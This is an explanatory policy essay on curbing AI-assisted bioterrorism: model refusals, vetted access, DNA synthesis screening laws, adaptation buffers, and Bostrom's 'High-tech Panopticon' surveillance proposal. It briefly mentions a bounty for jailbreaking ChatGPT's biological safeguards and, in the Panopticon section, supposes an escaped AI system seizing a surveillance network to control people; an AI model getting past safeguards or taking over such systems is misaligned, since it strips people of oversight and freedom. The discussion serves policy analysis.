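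## Proposals to restrict access and monitor dangerous activity

Governments and companies could let AI development continue while keeping its most dangerous uses away from the few people who want to cause mass destruction. This mainly addresses Type-1 dangers. An attacker needs a model that will help, then the right materials, then time to work unnoticed. Controls on models and materials inconvenience relatively few people but cover only some dangers. Monitoring everyone might cover many more but would be far more burdensome.

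### Controls on models

Most companies start by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to catch what the training misses. This hardly affects ordinary users, but the developer has to anticipate every way someone might ask. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak" that gets past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The reward helps the company find flaws, but people who want to misuse the model have little reason to report the flaws they find.

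Refusals also hinder scientists, who may ask the same questions as an attacker. Under vetted access, a developer offers sensitive abilities only to people whose identity and work it has checked. Suppose 100,000 researchers qualify. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the expected number among the researchers is 0.1, compared with 8,000 in the whole world. Vetting could therefore help a great deal even if it couldn't detect bad intentions, because it excludes almost everyone. It would also exclude some people with good reasons to want access, such as students and scientists at little-known institutions. An attacker might steal or rent a researcher's account, so the developer would still have to monitor how people used the model.

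Developers cannot restrict or monitor how people use a model on their own computers, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Developers could test models before release and keep the weights private if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded some limit. They could also leave the most hazardous biology out of the training data, although a user might supply the missing papers. The limit needs to apply to nearly every capable developer, because open-weight models are already close to closed ones at explaining published biology. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that Chinese AI relies more on open models, which makes it harder to govern in this way.

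In the United States, these controls are largely up to the companies. Congress has not passed any law creating broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous research on pathogens, but it prohibits research done purely on computers only if an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved. Anthropic proposed in June that governments require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

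### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets instructions for an engineered pathogen from an AI model still has to make it, which almost always requires synthetic DNA. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. An order for DNA reveals more about the buyer's plans than an order for pipettes does, because it specifies the sequence. Gene-length DNA also comes from only about 200 companies, about 70 per cent of which are in the United States, China and the EU.

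*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and says it has since developed reactively. Companies formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, but many others screen badly or not at all. IFP says its staff had a short piece of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

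Companies that sell synthetic DNA have little commercial reason to screen orders. They consider the risk small because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, and those that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid. Most of the cost comes from checking customers, which can mean looking up their publications and employers and searching sanctions lists. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI reduced the cost of these checks from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

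In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. The letter asks Congress to require companies to check both the sequence and the customer before they ship DNA or the machines that make it, and to keep records so that investigators could trace any threat that screening missed. It calls the evidence about present dangers "genuinely mixed", but warns that AI may remove the knowledge barriers that have kept malicious actors from acquiring biological weapons. The signatories hold differing views on AI, and include Kapoor, who opposes extraordinary government intervention in it.

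AI companies give up little by requesting rules for another industry, and the letter does not ask for any rules on their own models. But it was also signed by executives of several DNA companies, which would have to obey the law, though they would gain if it imposed the same costs on competitors that do not screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators, among the challenges for screening policy.

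### The law in late 2026

American policy became much stricter on November 5, when the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements, which come fully into force in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
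- Suppliers must use government-tested screening software, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that the software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not cover people who buy DNA with private money, which is how a member of the apocalyptic residual would probably pay. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would close much of this gap. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it directs the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen their orders and customers. Neither this bill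 nor a similar one in the House had passed by mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes the next Congress will pass a combined version. California has considered its own law, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

When IFP published its guide in June 2026, the EU and the UK had planned but not yet introduced mandatory screening. The EU's Biotech Act, which is mostly meant to reduce regulation, includes screening as a security measure. The UK has named mandatory screening a priority, and IFP cites an estimate that screening would bring British society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

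American rules may also change what companies do abroad. A German supplier told IFP that it had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty.

### Whether partial screening works

About a third of DNA suppliers are in China, and ChinaTalk warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the screening of DNA orders for everyone. It argues that the United States should bring up screening in its AI talks with China, because screening would be a small burden for both countries.

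IFP thinks the "weakest link" argument is mistaken. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was available, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. In IFP's model of DNA screening, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, but the benefits increase rapidly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to be screening by 2030.

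Who is right depends on what attackers know and what happens to those who fail. Suppose that companies that screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that an attacker chooses a company at random each time:

| Companies that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance that at least one of three gets through | Chance for one order if the attacker knows who screens |
|---|---|---|---|
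| 20% | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 10% |

If screening coverage is 80 per cent, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed, so reporting a suspicious order to the police matters as much as refusing it. Partial coverage is useless if attackers can find out which companies do not screen, so IFP opposes publishing a list of the companies that do. The new American policy may create something like such a list, because researchers need to know which suppliers they can use. A law that covered every supplier in the country would avoid this problem.

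Punishment would not deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual, but IFP's kind of deterrence depends partly on fear of failure. Someone willing to die in an attack may still give up on a plan that the police will probably stop.

Screening synthetic DNA helps most while few people are capable of an attack. If the expected number of capable attackers is 0.8 and each has a 28 per cent chance of getting the DNA, the chance that at least one gets it is about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent without screening. With 80 capable attackers, about 22 would get the DNA. Screening software also has to keep up with AI-designed sequences, which it has already missed once. Screening does nothing about Type-1 dangers that do not involve synthetic DNA, such as the "easy nukes" story, in which the ingredients are already in people's homes.

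### Buying time to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that restricting access to AI only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. When a leading company first builds a model with such an ability, few others can afford to match it. The cost then falls until a great many people can. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare, instead of trying to keep the ability from ever spreading.

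If the first such model costs $1 billion to train, and that cost falls 2.5-fold a year, as it roughly did for GPT-2, the cost will reach $1 million in about seven and a half years. But the buffer could be much shorter, because it ends as soon as anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could use this time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent. Society can try to avoid harmful uses, defend itself when they occur, or remedy the damage afterwards. For an engineered pandemic, DNA screening would help people avoid an attack, clean indoor air would defend them against infection, and rapid vaccine production would limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues want governments and others to regularly assess the risks, assess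 possible responses and carry them out.

Governments can easily waste the time a buffer provides. The new American policy on DNA screening came out 15 months after its deadline and will take another 11 months to come fully into force. A two-year buffer starting at that deadline would end before this fairly simple measure was fully in force, even for federally funded research.

Against a weapon with no affordable defence, the buffer would help only if people used it to find a reliable way to stop every attacker.

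### The High-tech Panopticon

Besides monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filters, Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, better systems for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Checks on staff could be particularly useful if a new technology required specialised equipment for its first few years, because few people could then misuse it. But each measure covers only some dangers, and may work only for a while.

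Bostrom thinks general protection against Type-1 dangers would require states to be able to stop almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Suppose all 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual attempted an attack, and a single success would devastate civilisation. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would have to keep each attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 76,000.

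Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that continuously records video and sound. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and AI check that the officers do not abuse their power.

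Bostrom thinks falling costs might make it possible to monitor everyone in the world for about $140 per person per year, though this is not an estimate of what the system would have cost when he wrote. At that price, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He suggests that the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Mass surveillance on this scale would be impossible without AI, because it would take too many people. If an officer could watch ten people at a time for eight hours a day, watching eight billion people around the clock would require 2.4 billion officers. If AI did the watching and sent an officer ten minutes of video per person per year, about 670,000 full-time officers would be enough, or one for every 12,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every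 180 people.

Dictators have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and those people can refuse orders, leak secrets or change sides. AI would remove much of this check on their power. Software that recognises someone building a weapon could also be trained to recognise someone organising a strike. If a government could find all its opponents before they gathered support, its rule might last indefinitely. As AI makes surveillance cheaper, more governments will be able to afford it, whether or not they are worried about black ball technologies.

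Mistakes would also be common unless the software were extremely accurate. If it flagged all 8,000 plotters but also one in 1,000 other people, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. If human officers investigated, most of these cases might end in a brief conversation. But Bostrom also considers a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

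Even perfect surveillance within one country would leave serious gaps. If a single attack could kill billions, every country would need equally reliable policing. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need a way to compel states that refused, even if they refused to protect their citizens' privacy. Surveillance could make Type-2a dangers worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. The tags would also not stop an AI system that had escaped human control. If such a system took over the surveillance network, it could use the network to control people.

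### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to justify such drastic surveillance could leave governments too little time. He says building a reliable system and winning public support for it would take many years, but there might be only hours or days of warning. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper, and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. If watching everyone were the only protection, the system would already have to exist.

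He suggests that governments could build the system in advance but leave most of its powers unused. He admits that this might amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle and tempting to misuse. If the chance of someone seizing control of the system and using it to stay in power were 0.5 per cent each year, it would grow to 39 per cent over a century.

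To reduce this risk, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. Suppose five parties must agree and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000. If the same ruler appoints all five, that chance could be close to 10 per cent.

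Requiring more permissions also makes the system less reliable in an emergency. If each of the five parties had a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable or wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block a necessary response would be 23 per cent. Governments could let the parties overrule one another, but that would make abuse easier again. Cryptography can enforce rules about who must agree, but it cannot make the parties independent or stop a government from changing the rules.

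Bostrom makes two further replies to the fear of tyranny. Building a surveillance system carefully in calm times may keep a frightened government from building a worse one during a crisis. And even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth the risk. The first reply assumes that a government in a crisis would keep the safeguards it inherited. It might instead remove them and use the existing system as most of what it needs for a police state.

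Bostrom says he is giving one reason for surveillance, as he does for world government, and has not weighed it against the opposing reasons, which he considers serious. This is a fair answer to critics who treat the Panopticon as a recommendation, but it leaves the most difficult comparison to his readers. A permanent tyranny, like gradual disempowerment, might not count as devastation but could still be an existential catastrophe. A government could therefore prevent devastation and, in doing so, cause something Bostrom considers worse.
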